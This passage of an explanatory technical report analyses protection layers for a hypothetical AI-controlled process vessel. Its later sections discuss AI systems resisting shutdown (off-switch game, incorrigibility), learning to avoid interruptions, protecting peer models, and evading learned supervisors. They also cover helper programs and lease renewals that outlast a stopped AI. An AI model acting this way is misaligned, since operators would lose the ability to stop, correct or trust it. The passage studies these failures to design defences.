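A third channel of the same kind would lower the last probability only to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, because the common-cause part stays the same. If both thermometers act on one valve and that valve accounts for most of a channel's failures, the design is barely better than a single channel.

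Adding channels also causes more false trips when any one of them can stop the process. Many plants therefore install three and stop the process only when at least two signal a trip, so one faulty thermometer can neither shut down the vessel nor keep it running. With the same 5% share, this arrangement fails in about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, only slightly more often than the two-channel design.

### Identical units on Ariane 5

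The European rocket Ariane 5 had two identical units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one on standby. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, both failed within a fraction of a second of each other. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence.

The units ran software from the earlier Ariane 4. One routine, which had no use after lift-off, converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 4 never reached this limit at that stage of flight, but Ariane 5 did. The conversion failed and the active unit shut itself down, as its designers had intended for a broken processor. The standby had received the same data and already shut down for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data and used to swing the engine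 nozzles to full deflection.

The designers had prepared for random hardware faults, where switching to a healthy standby makes sense. The fault that occurred would affect every identical unit (a common-cause share of effectively 100%), so a third one would have failed too.

A standby AI that is a copy of the primary has the same weaknesses. Even two different networks could share errors if they were trained in the same flawed simulator. A trip with its own thermometer and a few lines of logic is a much better backup because it has so little in common with either AI.

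### Software failures in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have some of the best records of digital control failures. Liu and Ma of Idaho National Laboratory analysed these records in the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026. US plants filed 1,580 reports of significant events between 2016 and 2023. A keyword search picked out 206, and Liu and Ma confirmed that 43 of these involved failures of digital control equipment. They classed 23 as hardware failures and 20 as software failures. Design and modelling errors caused nine of the software failures, incorrect logic settings caused five, and wrong configurations or setpoints caused five.

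The digital share of all reports rose from 1.4% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2023, mainly because the total number of reports fell from 364 to 144. Turbine control and feedwater control accounted for about 40% of the digital failures, and reactor protection for about 7%.

This analysis does not count common-cause failures, but Liu and Ma review older studies of them. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American electricity industry's research body, evaluated 322 digital events from 1987 to 2006. Of the 49 in safety-related systems, 27 involved a defect present in more than one redundant channel, but none disabled a whole safety system. One flaw, in an automatic self-test, came close because it could, under certain conditions, have blocked the signals that start emergency cooling, although operators could still have acted by hand. A later study by Brookhaven National Laboratory found 97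 digital events between 2005 and 2016 and judged 18 to be potential or confirmed common-cause failures.

EPRI's study found no complete failure, which is reassuring, but safety systems rarely have to act, so a shared defect can go unnoticed for years. European researchers found that one plant learned only years after installation that the relays in its emergency diesel generators contained software. Until then, nobody could have included that software in a common-cause analysis.

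Grosvenor and colleagues' GURU paper cites the June 2026 report for the claim that software faults in identical copies are the main common-cause concern in digital control. The report makes this claim in its literature review, but the 43 events don't test it.

Experts also disagree about whether a figure such as 5% means anything for software. EPRI has used pooled data to propose 5% as a general value for digital equipment at plants that have first shown they dealt with systematic errors. Many engineers object that a software fault has no failure rate in the usual sense, because it causes a failure every time its trigger occurs and never otherwise. Risk analysts reply that they can still use data and expert judgment to estimate how likely such a failure is.

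With a 20% share, the vessel's two channels would fail in about 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, nearly four times the result for 5%. If both channels run the same program, the plant should use the pessimistic end of the range or make the channels different so that it doesn't have to choose.

Criterion 22 calls for such diversity "to the extent practical". The introduction to the criteria still lists simultaneous systematic failures of redundant equipment as a matter that NRC has not yet suitably defined, but applicants must consider these failures anyway. Most redundant digital designs, however, use similar platforms or software, according to *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021), also from Idaho National Laboratory.

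On the vessel, one channel could use a digital thermometer and a safety computer, and the other could use a mechanical pressure switch and a relay. This is probably better than using two programs written by different teams. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program independently, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

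### When the AI keeps reaching the limit

The λT/2 calculation assumes that demands are rare compared with tests. Suppose the plant retrains the AI to save time, and the AI now runs the vessel so hot that the vessel reaches the trip point once a month.

If the engineers keep the old estimate of one demand every two years, they will badly understate the risk. If they put twelve demands a year into the old formula, they get 0.053 failed trips a year, or one every 19 years. That rate is too high for a channel that fails only once in 114 years, because each hidden failure causes only one failed trip before someone repairs the channel.

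A better formula takes account of this. With λ in failures per year (0.00876), D random demands a year and a yearly test, the expected number of failed trips a year is

λ · [1 − (1 − e⁻ᴰ)/D]

| Demands a year (illustrative) | Failed trips a year, old formula | Failed trips a year, better formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0022 | 0.0019 |
| 12 | 0.053 | 0.0080 |
| 365 | 1.6 | 0.0087 |

Monthly demands make a failed trip about four times as likely as before. With even more frequent demands, the result approaches λ, because nearly every hidden failure meets a demand before the next test can find it, and the yearly test provides almost no protection. Similarly, IEC 61511 uses the frequency of dangerous failures per hour instead of the probability of failure on demand when there is more than one demand a year.

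Even the better formula may be optimistic. It assumes that λ stays the same, but a valve that slams shut every month wears faster than one that moves once a year. It also assumes that demands arrive at random, whereas an AI might reach the limit repeatedly on the same cold morning, perhaps while one channel is out of service for a test.

An AI can also reduce demands on the protection system. Yokogawa reported a steadier process at Fadhili, which should mean fewer approaches to the limits. A plant should therefore measure the demand rate by logging every trip and every time the run-time monitor takes over from the AI. Retraining the AI can change this rate, so engineers should treat retraining as a change to the safety calculation, even if nobody has touched the protection system.

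### Bypasses that stay in place

Technicians often have to bypass a trip to test or repair it without stopping the process. The bypass makes the logic ignore a sensor or keeps the valve open. If they forget to remove it, the plant runs without that protection while the equipment still looks normal.

A very similar failure occurred at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, in December 2005, when the gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and nobody had fitted one. The people who installed and operated the switch did not understand what the padlock was for. The tank overflowed, and the resulting explosion injured 43 people.

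Even short bypasses greatly increase the probability of failure on demand. If the vessel has one channel and technicians bypass it for two days a year, the probability rises by 48 / 8,760, or 0.0055, which more than doubles it from 0.0044 to about 0.0099. For the two-channel design with 5% common cause, bypassing both channels for just over two hours a year would double the probability. If a full bypass stays in place all year, there is about a 39% chance that the vessel will need the trip that year and not have it.

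In nuclear plants, Criterion 21 forbids taking a channel out of service if that would reduce redundancy below the required minimum, unless the plant can show that the system is still reliable enough. The NRC's review criteria for reactor trip systems also include an indication of bypassed and inoperable equipment.

A bypass of the vessel's trip should require a physical key, appear on the operators' main screen while it is active, and expire on a timer. If the timer runs out while a technician is still working, the trip becomes active again, which may stop production but keeps the vessel protected. The incoming shift should check every active bypass before taking over.

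It also makes sense to switch the vessel to the PID fallback during a bypass, because the plant is then least protected against a mistake by the AI. The key that disables the trip can also disconnect the AI from the valve, so that the changeover is automatic.

### Machine learning inside the protection system

Functional safety is the engineering of equipment that people rely on to prevent harm. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, assumes that engineers can specify what the software should do and check that it does. The 2010 edition lists AI fault correction as "not recommended" at every safety level except the lowest.

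Newer work treats the subject in more detail. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report numbered TR 5469, covers three uses of AI. On the vessel, they would look like this:

- A neural network decides when to trip.
- A conventional trip protects the vessel from an AI controller.
- An AI system helps engineers write or check the trip logic.

The second use matches the design described so far. The third is easier to accept than the first because a person can read and test a few lines of logic, regardless of how they were written.

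The report gives guidance, not requirements that a plant could be certified against. In May 2024 ISO/IEC registered a successor project, TS 22440, planned in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. It covers the same three uses and, according to ISO/IEC, also the specifics of machine learning and how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

The argument for using a learned model in a safety function is that some dangers have no simple measurement. For example, a camera with a trained network might detect that a person has climbed into a machine. On the vessel, a model that combines thirty readings might detect a runaway reaction several minutes before the temperature reaches 120 °C. A simple trip cannot do this, so refusing to use the model could allow accidents that it would have prevented.

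It is difficult to prove that the model works. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in 1,000 demands, engineers need about 3,000 representative demands without a single failure. At one real demand every two years, that would take 6,000 years, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation. The result then depends on whether the simulator includes the emergencies that will occur. Retraining the model may also invalidate earlier tests. Trip logic that is only a few lines long is easier to verify, because engineers can often test every path through it.

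The model's own confidence doesn't solve this. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a learned model can be confidently wrong in conditions its training data didn't cover, because its confidence is unreliable in those same conditions. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument holds for a trip, which has to work in the rare conditions that training data tends to lack.

A plant can get some of the benefit by letting the model cause a trip but never prevent one. The simple trip at 120 °C stays in place, and the reliability calculation leaves the model out. If the model fails to detect a danger, the vessel is no worse protected than before.

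The drawback is false trips. A model that checks the vessel every 10 seconds makes 8,640 checks a day, so one false alarm in 10,000 checks would stop production almost daily. Requiring several checks in a row to agree would help, but less than expected if the same odd reading persists through all of them. If the false trips continue, operators will want to bypass the model, and they must be able to do that without bypassing the simple trip.

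## When one AI system supervises another

The supervising AI on the hypothetical vessel has more control than a model that can cause a trip but never prevent one. It chooses the target temperature and can overrule the subordinate AI while the process runs. The protection it provides depends on how many of the subordinate's mistakes it catches and on what its own mistakes can do to the vessel.

### What a learned supervisor can add

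The subordinate AI sends 8,640 valve commands a day, and thirty such controllers would send about a quarter of a million. No operator could judge every command from even one controller, but a supervising AI can check each command before the next one is due.

A supervising AI can also use far more of the plant's measurements than a fixed rule does. Suppose the valve opening creeps from 40% to 48% over a week while the temperature reading stays at 90 °C. Neither number breaks a limit, but the vessel shouldn't need more steam unless something has changed. The heating surface may be dirty, the inflow may be colder, or the thermometer may be reading low, in which case the vessel is hotter than 90 °C. A model trained on years of normal operation could flag this combination even though no engineer wrote a rule for it. A Simplex monitor would miss it unless its designers had included the fault in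 their model of the process.

Unlike the Simplex monitor, the learned supervisor doesn't come with a proof, so its value has to be judged by measuring how often it is right.

### When both systems make the same mistake

Suppose the subordinate AI errs in 1% of its decisions and the supervisor misses 10% of those errors. Then errors go uncaught in 0.1% of all decisions (0.01 × 0.10). If shared training makes the supervisor miss 60% of the errors, that figure rises to 0.6%.

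| Errors the supervisor misses (illustrative) | Share of decisions that are uncaught errors | Uncaught errors a day |
|---|---|---|
| All (no supervisor) | 1% | 86 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 52 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 9 |

A second supervisor catches few additional errors if it has the same training as the first. Suppose five-ninths of the errors fall in a blind spot that the first supervisor shares with the system it supervises, and it misses 10% of the rest. It then misses 60% of all errors, as shown in the table. The second supervisor has the same blind spot, so the two together still miss 56%.

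Shared blind spots also produce long runs of errors, which matter more than the average error rate. One wrong command heats the vessel by at most 0.7 °C before the next command. At full steam, the supervisor would have to miss 36 commands in a row before the trip became unavoidable. That would practically never happen if each miss were an independent 10% chance, but in a shared blind spot the supervisor misses all 36.

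Training both systems on the same simulator is one likely cause of shared errors. Suppose both learned that the hot metal adds 6 °C after the steam stops, but the real vessel now adds 9 °C. The subordinate cuts the steam at 94 °C, predicting a peak of 100 °C. The supervisor makes the same prediction and approves, and the vessel reaches 103 °C.

### Correlated errors between language models

The best measurements of shared errors come from studies of language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

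| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace, and 97.5% of pairs on Helm, agreed more often than chance. On HuggingFace, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared base architecture by about 8. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also correlated.

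Buying the supervisor from a different vendor helps, but not much. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed, although neither company had publicly stated a connection between the models. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across developers and architectures. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure.

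Kim's group then had some models grade others. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, so each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. In a plant, too, the supervisor is likely to be more capable than the system it checks. The group advises checking each judge's grades for each model against known correct answers.

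The 60% on Helm covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is different from the 60% in the vessel calculation. A supervisor's miss rate also depends on how often the supervisor itself is wrong. If it would be wrong on about half of the questions the subordinate gets wrong, and would make the same mistake in 60% of those cases, it misses 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the subordinate's errors. If the two made the same mistake only at the chance rate of one third, it would miss about 17%.

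These results apply best to language-model agents that plan or supervise, and only loosely to plant controllers. A reinforcement-learning policy that moves a valve learns from a simulator or plant data, and it outputs a number on a scale rather than one of four answers. Two such policies could have much less in common than two language models, or much more if they share a simulator. No public measurements seem to exist for plant controllers.

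A plant can measure how often its own supervising AI misses bad commands from the subordinate by feeding it known bad commands on a test system. If the supervisor misses 10 out of 100, its true miss rate is probably between 5% and 18%, provided the test errors resemble real ones. Some of the test errors should therefore come from the plant's incident records, because errors generated in the simulator the two systems share won't include problems that the simulator leaves out.

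### The supervisor's inputs and authority

Training can also teach the subordinate to get past its supervisor. If the subordinate loses reward whenever the supervisor blocks a command, training favours commands that the supervisor lets through, both safe ones and dangerous ones that the supervisor fails to recognise. In experiments by William Saunders and colleagues in 2018, a learning agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions. Engineers should therefore measure the supervisor's miss rate again after retraining the subordinate, even if they haven't changed the supervisor.

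Language models may share text inputs, such as a maintenance log, and one misleading entry could mislead both systems. A supervisor may also approve a bad command because the subordinate's explanation of it is persuasive. It is safer to give the supervisor the command without the explanation, along with measurements from separate sensors.

Someone has to check the supervisor. A third AI above it would need checking too, so the chain of supervision has to end in something people can verify, such as the gate's fixed limits and the trip.

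The supervisor, like a learned trip, should only be able to intervene in the safe direction, by reducing the steam or handing the valve to the fallback. Its mistakes then mostly reduce production.

False alarms remain a problem. If the supervisor objects to 1% of correct commands, it raises about 86 false alarms a day, more than the 78 incorrect commands it catches at a 10% miss rate.

A language-model supervisor might also fail to act on what it finds. In 2026, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reported that models asked to carry out tasks that would shut down another model sometimes acted to protect it. These were test scenarios, not plant control, but the results are a good reason not to rely on one model to shut down another.

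### What a controller learns from interruptions

When a supervisor or operator interrupts a controller that is still learning, the controller also learns from the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or get a larger reward for fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Because trips outside now often bring no reward, the robot has more incentive to stay indoors, even though the person only meant to keep it dry.

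In one numerical example, an agent chooses at each step between A, which earns 1, and B, which earns 0.9. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so always choosing A is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and always choosing B is worth 1.8. But A leads to a state where an operator interrupts the agent at least half the time, and an interruption earns nothing, which brings A's value below 1.75. An agent that treats interruptions as part of the task therefore settles on B, and the operator never interrupts it again.

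On the vessel, this could be harmless if operators intervened only when there was real danger. But if they intervene whenever an alarm sounds, the controller may learn to keep the reading just below the alarm threshold.

A learning method is safely interruptible if interruptions during learning do not change what it eventually learns to do. More exactly, if the interruptions stopped, the learned policy should come ever closer to the best policy for the original task. This has to hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any behaviour that the interruption imposes. Orseau and Armstrong write the interrupted policy as

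θI · σ + (1 − θI) · π

π is the agent's own policy, and σ is the policy imposed on it, such as "close the valve". The variable I is 1 if someone has pressed the button and 0 otherwise. θ is the probability that the agent follows σ if the button has been pressed.

Two standard methods differ on this point. Q-learning and Sarsa (short for state, action, reward, state, action) both keep a table of values Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the entry towards a new estimate, where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and γ is the weight given to later rewards:

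- Q-learning: r + γ · (the value of the best action in s′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · (the value of the action that actually followed in s′)

Suppose the subordinate AI opens the valve and receives a reward of 1. Its best next action has a value of 10, but the operator closes the valve instead, which has a value of 2. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, Q-learning estimates the value of opening the valve as 1 + 9 = 10, the same as if nobody had intervened. Sarsa's estimate is 1 + 1.8 = 2.8, so it rates opening the valve lower because an operator stepped in afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by replacing the imposed action in the estimate with one drawn from the agent's own policy. They leave open whether every learning method can be corrected, including policy search, which adjusts a policy directly.

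*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls Q-learning's behaviour a form of ignorance, because the agent acts as if it will always be free to choose the best action later. This is a problem when interruptions are known in advance. If technicians stop the vessel at 2 a.m. every night, the controller ought to prepare for it, but Q-learning gives it no reason to. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

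Their proof also requires that the agent sometimes ignore the button, which no plant could accept on live equipment. This lets the agent keep exploring, and it happens less often as θ rises slowly from below 1 toward 1. One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ = 1 − c/ln t after t steps, where c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1 and a decision every 10 seconds, the controller would still ignore about one interruption in 15 after a year.

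The schedule should therefore be used in a simulator. In the plant, engineers can freeze the policy so that it doesn't learn from interruptions. The problem returns if they later retrain it on the plant's logs, because the logs contain every intervention.

### When several controllers learn together

A group of controllers may be unsafe even if each one uses a safely interruptible method. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars and reduces their reward. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, which deters Adam from braking even though his brake still works.

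El Mhamdi and colleagues define dynamic safe interruptibility for groups of learners. The learners must still try every action in every state, and interruptions must not affect how they update their values after a given state and action. Q-learning meets this definition if every learner observes the actions of all the others, but not if each observes only its own.

A small game proves the negative result. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. The first agent finds that 0 rarely earns a reward, although it would be a good choice if nobody interrupted the other agent.

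Something similar could happen on the vessel. The supervising AI sets a target of 90 °C, but an operator is holding the valve partly closed during an inspection, so the vessel stays at 85 °C. If the supervising AI learns only from its own targets and the resulting temperatures, it may learn to set a target of 95 °C when the vessel should be at 90 °C. When the operator releases the valve, the vessel heats to 95 °C.

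The remedy is to tell every learner whenever any of them is interrupted, and to delete the interrupted steps from the data before learning. The arbiter at the valve already has this information. But deletion can introduce bias if interruptions depend on the outcome of an action. Suppose an operator steps in whenever the vessel passes 98 °C. Deleting those steps leaves data in which the vessel never gets that hot, so the controller could learn that none of its actions lead there. The proofs also cover only learners that store their values in tables, and El Mhamdi's group leaves neural networks for later work.

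### The off-switch game

An AI that plans ahead might avoid being shut down even if it has never been shut down before, because it can't reach its goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse when such an AI would leave its off switch alone. The AI tries to do what is good for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act immediately without asking the human, it can propose the action and let the human either approve it or switch the AI off, or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

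Suppose the supervising AI is considering a new target temperature. The change is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, in arbitrary units.

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Deferring to a perfect human is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human stops every bad change.
- Deferring to a human who errs at rate e is worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e.

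Deferring to the operator is better when 7 − 13e is greater than 1, that is, when the operator's error rate e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. So even an operator who is wrong 40% of the time is worth consulting. This result changes quickly as the AI becomes more confident.

| Probability that the change is good, as the AI estimates it | Acting at once | Deferring | Deferring wins while e is below |
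|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 − 13e | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |

If the AI is certain, it gains nothing by deferring to someone who might err. Refusing to defer can be reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

The danger is overconfidence. If the AI puts the probability that its action is right at 0.99 when it is really 0.7, it will bypass an operator who errs 10% of the time. Its average payoff is then 1, compared with 5.7 if it had deferred. The AI needs an accurate estimate of how often it is wrong, because making it as uncertain as possible would leave it of little use.

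### Objections to the game

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that an AI's incentive to defer to people disappears when its programming is wrong, which is when people need to be able to shut it down. In his example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the AI values the bad gamble at +54. The faulty AI takes the bad gamble in 5% of all cases, for an average loss of 2.5, more than the other cases can gain. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty AI calculates that ignoring it is better.

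If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to obey the button, the human can order the safe action and shut down any AI that gambles anyway. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But this fails again if the AI can avoid the situations in which the button works. This is a reason to give the vessel a stop that acts on the equipment and doesn't depend on the AI's calculations.

The game also assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI has code for deleting files on a computer. Only the human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new system, and only the AI knows which system the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely.

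| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best by approving only on the new system, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The AI therefore does better by sometimes bypassing a perfectly rational human. A plant controller with thousands of sensor readings may be in a similar position with its operator.

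If the AI could pass on everything it observes, it could always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues find that giving the human somewhat more information, or allowing limited messages, can make the AI defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves a favourable result for this type of agent under four conditions. Two of them are that the agent knows what the human observes and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown, and neither would be easy to guarantee in a control room.

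Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether an AI would value learning about human preferences and whether it could be certain of learning the right ones. Hadfield-Menell's group also acknowledges that the human is the AI's only source of information in the game. An AI with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both what information the AI has and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

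The game is useful for choosing how to train a supervising AI and what to show its operators, but it can't replace a switch that the AI cannot disable.

### Subordinates that stay correctable

An AI may accept its own shutdown and still leave other systems running. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. The original requirements, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates, are that such a system:

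- tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off,
- does not manipulate or deceive its programmers,
- tends to repair broken safety measures,
- preserves people's ability to correct it as it evolves.

Later work applies the last requirement to other systems that the AI creates. In Carey's version, an AI should have an incentive to create sub-agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) calls this "corrigible progeny". *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) distinguishes helpers from successors and requires both to accept shutdown.

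Suppose the vessel's supervising AI starts a separate program to look for settings that save steam. At 2 a.m. the operator stops the supervising AI, and it shuts down as it should. But the program has its own account and keeps sending targets to the subordinate AI. The operator's screen shows that the supervisor is off, so nobody looks for another source of commands.

A subordinate system could lack a working stop by mistake, but a badly designed reward could also favour this. Carey examines a proposal to reward an AI as much for shutting down as for continuing, so that it has no reason to prefer either. In his example, the AI allows shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the button if doing so would slightly increase it. He draws the same conclusion for sub-agents, where a very small gain in reward could be enough for the AI to favour a helper without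 a working stop.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) shows how to convert a goal into a corrigible version, which designers can extend to any new agents the AI creates. However, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent is safe after someone has hacked it, although checks over a limited number of steps are possible. This is another reason to give subordinates a narrow set of outputs.

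A plant can also enforce the requirement from outside. No AI should be able to create an account or grant a permission it doesn't hold itself. Every program it starts should appear on the operator's screen under the name of the AI that started it, and the program's authority should end when that AI's does.

The device that grants leases should never let a helper's lease outlast that of the AI that started it. Without this limit, if each lease lasts 500 ms and the operator stops renewing the supervising AI's, the supervising AI could still renew its helper's lease just before its own expires. The helper could do the same for the subordinate, which could then keep commanding the valve for up to 1.5 seconds. A helper that can renew its own lease could continue indefinitely.

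The operator's stop command should go straight to the arbiter, which rejects commands from the supervising AI and everything it started, and gives control of the valve to the fallback controller. Engineers can test this by letting the supervising AI start a harmless helper, stopping the supervising AI, and sending a target from the helper's account. The arbiter should reject that target.

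## Human approval and the time it takes

The stop command protects the vessel only if an operator sends it in time. Their ability to do so depends on their duties, because approving every command is a very different job from watching for trouble.

### Four forms of oversight

| Form | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Accepts or refuses every command | The command never reaches the valve |
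| Veto window | May cancel a command during a set delay | The command goes ahead |
| Approved range | Sets limits within which the AI acts freely | The AI continues inside the limits but cannot leave them |
| Watching, with the power to intervene | Follows the process and takes over if necessary | The AI continues |

The subordinate AI issues 8,640 valve commands a day, too many for a person to approve each one in advance. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), participants used a decision tree to classify objects as hostile or not in two-minute rounds. Their accuracy roughly matched a model in which each decision takes 12 seconds and any task after the tenth in a round gets a random answer. At 12 seconds each, approving a day's valve commands would take one person almost 29 hours.

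A veto on single valve moves would hardly be better, since the operator would have less than 10 seconds to object. But the subordinate could publish a plan, such as "between 38 and 45% open for the next 15 minutes", and the operator could veto that. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes similar choices in software agents. Some tools require one decision on a whole plan, and others require a decision only when the agent would go beyond its current scope.

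The supervising AI changes its target only a few times an hour, so an operator could approve each change, but it makes sense to save the operator's attention for the changes that matter. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, passes low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. On the vessel, the gate could block any target above 95 °C, pass targets between 88 and 92 °C, and send the others to the operator. The band has to stay fixed around 90 °C so that the AI can't raise the target above the band in small steps without approval.

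Someone also has to choose the vessel's range well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who approved a software agent's actions one by one with people who wrote rules for it in advance. Those who approved actions individually let through 96 of the 238 actions that overreached, or 40%. The advance rules did worse, blocking 25 percentage points less overreach in the first randomised sample (95% confidence interval about 10 to 40 points). Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, and none of them ran a plant, but the result is still a good reason to take the range from the hazard analysis instead of asking an operator to make one up.

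### The operator's time budget

Suppose an alarm sounds at 100 °C, and the operator needs 10 minutes to notice it, diagnose the problem and cut the steam. At full steam, using the vessel's illustrative figures, the temperature reaches

100 + (10 × 4) + 6 = 146 °C

This is above the 140 °C at which the vessel is damaged. If the trip works, it shuts off the steam after 5 minutes and the operator isn't needed. If it fails, the operator is 1.5 minutes too late.

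Limiting how far the valve can open allows more time to respond. At 55% open, the vessel warms by 1 °C a minute, so with the same slow response it peaks at 100 + 10 + 6 = 116 °C, below the trip temperature.

| Valve limit (illustrative) | Heating rate | Peak after a 10-minute response, if the trip fails | Time from the alarm to prevent a trip | Time from the alarm to prevent damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
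| None | 4 °C a minute | 146 °C | 3.5 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| 60% | 1.3 °C a minute | 119 °C | 10.5 minutes | 25.5 minutes |
| 55% | 1 °C a minute | 116 °C | 14 minutes | 34 minutes |

These times assume the usual inflow of cold material. If that inflow drops so far that a 30% opening would hold the temperature steady, a 55% opening heats the vessel by about 1.7 °C a minute. The temperature then peaks at 123 °C, which is high enough to cause a trip.

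### Response times in process and nuclear safety

Process engineers do a similar calculation for real alarms. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, calculate the process safety time by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by the rate of change. For the vessel at full steam, this is (140 − 100) / 4 = 10 minutes, and residual heat reduces that by 1.5 minutes.

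They applied the method to a distillation column in a para-xylene plant and checked the results with a dynamic simulation. The three dangers were a hot compressor outlet, high pressure and a low liquid level. Each left operators far less time to respond than the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarms, recommends for an alarm that counts as a safety measure. The plant therefore couldn't rely on operators to prevent any of them.

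Process-safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) give a shorter minimum in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, where IPL stands for independent protection layer. They want operators to have more than 5 minutes if they can solve the problem from the control room, and more than 10 if they have to go into the plant. They also usually want this allowance to be at most half of the process safety time. At full steam, half is exactly 5 minutes, so the vessel narrowly misses even the control-room minimum. With the 55% limit, half is 20 minutes, which is enough for either case.

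Nuclear regulators are more cautious. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), its guidance for Britain's nuclear inspectors, ONR expects a plant to be able to go about 30 minutes without human action once the operators know that a safety system has to act. It also cites international guidance suggesting 60 minutes for work out in the plant. ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure is not based on a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The reasoning is that people make the most mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. Operators may start a safety system during this period, but they should not be able to switch off one that is working correctly.

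There is a case for allowing less time if the task is simple. ONR's example is a crane driver, who is already controlling the load and can make almost any fault safe by stopping the crane. Shutting off the steam is nearly as simple, and that is a reason to let the vessel's operators close the valve before diagnosing the fault.

| Time a person needs (illustrative vessel, trip failed) | Peak at full steam | Peak with the 55% limit |
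|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 126 °C | 111 °C |
| 10 minutes | 146 °C, damage | 116 °C |
| 30 minutes | Damage | 136 °C |
| 60 minutes | Damage | Damage |

### How much credit a person can have

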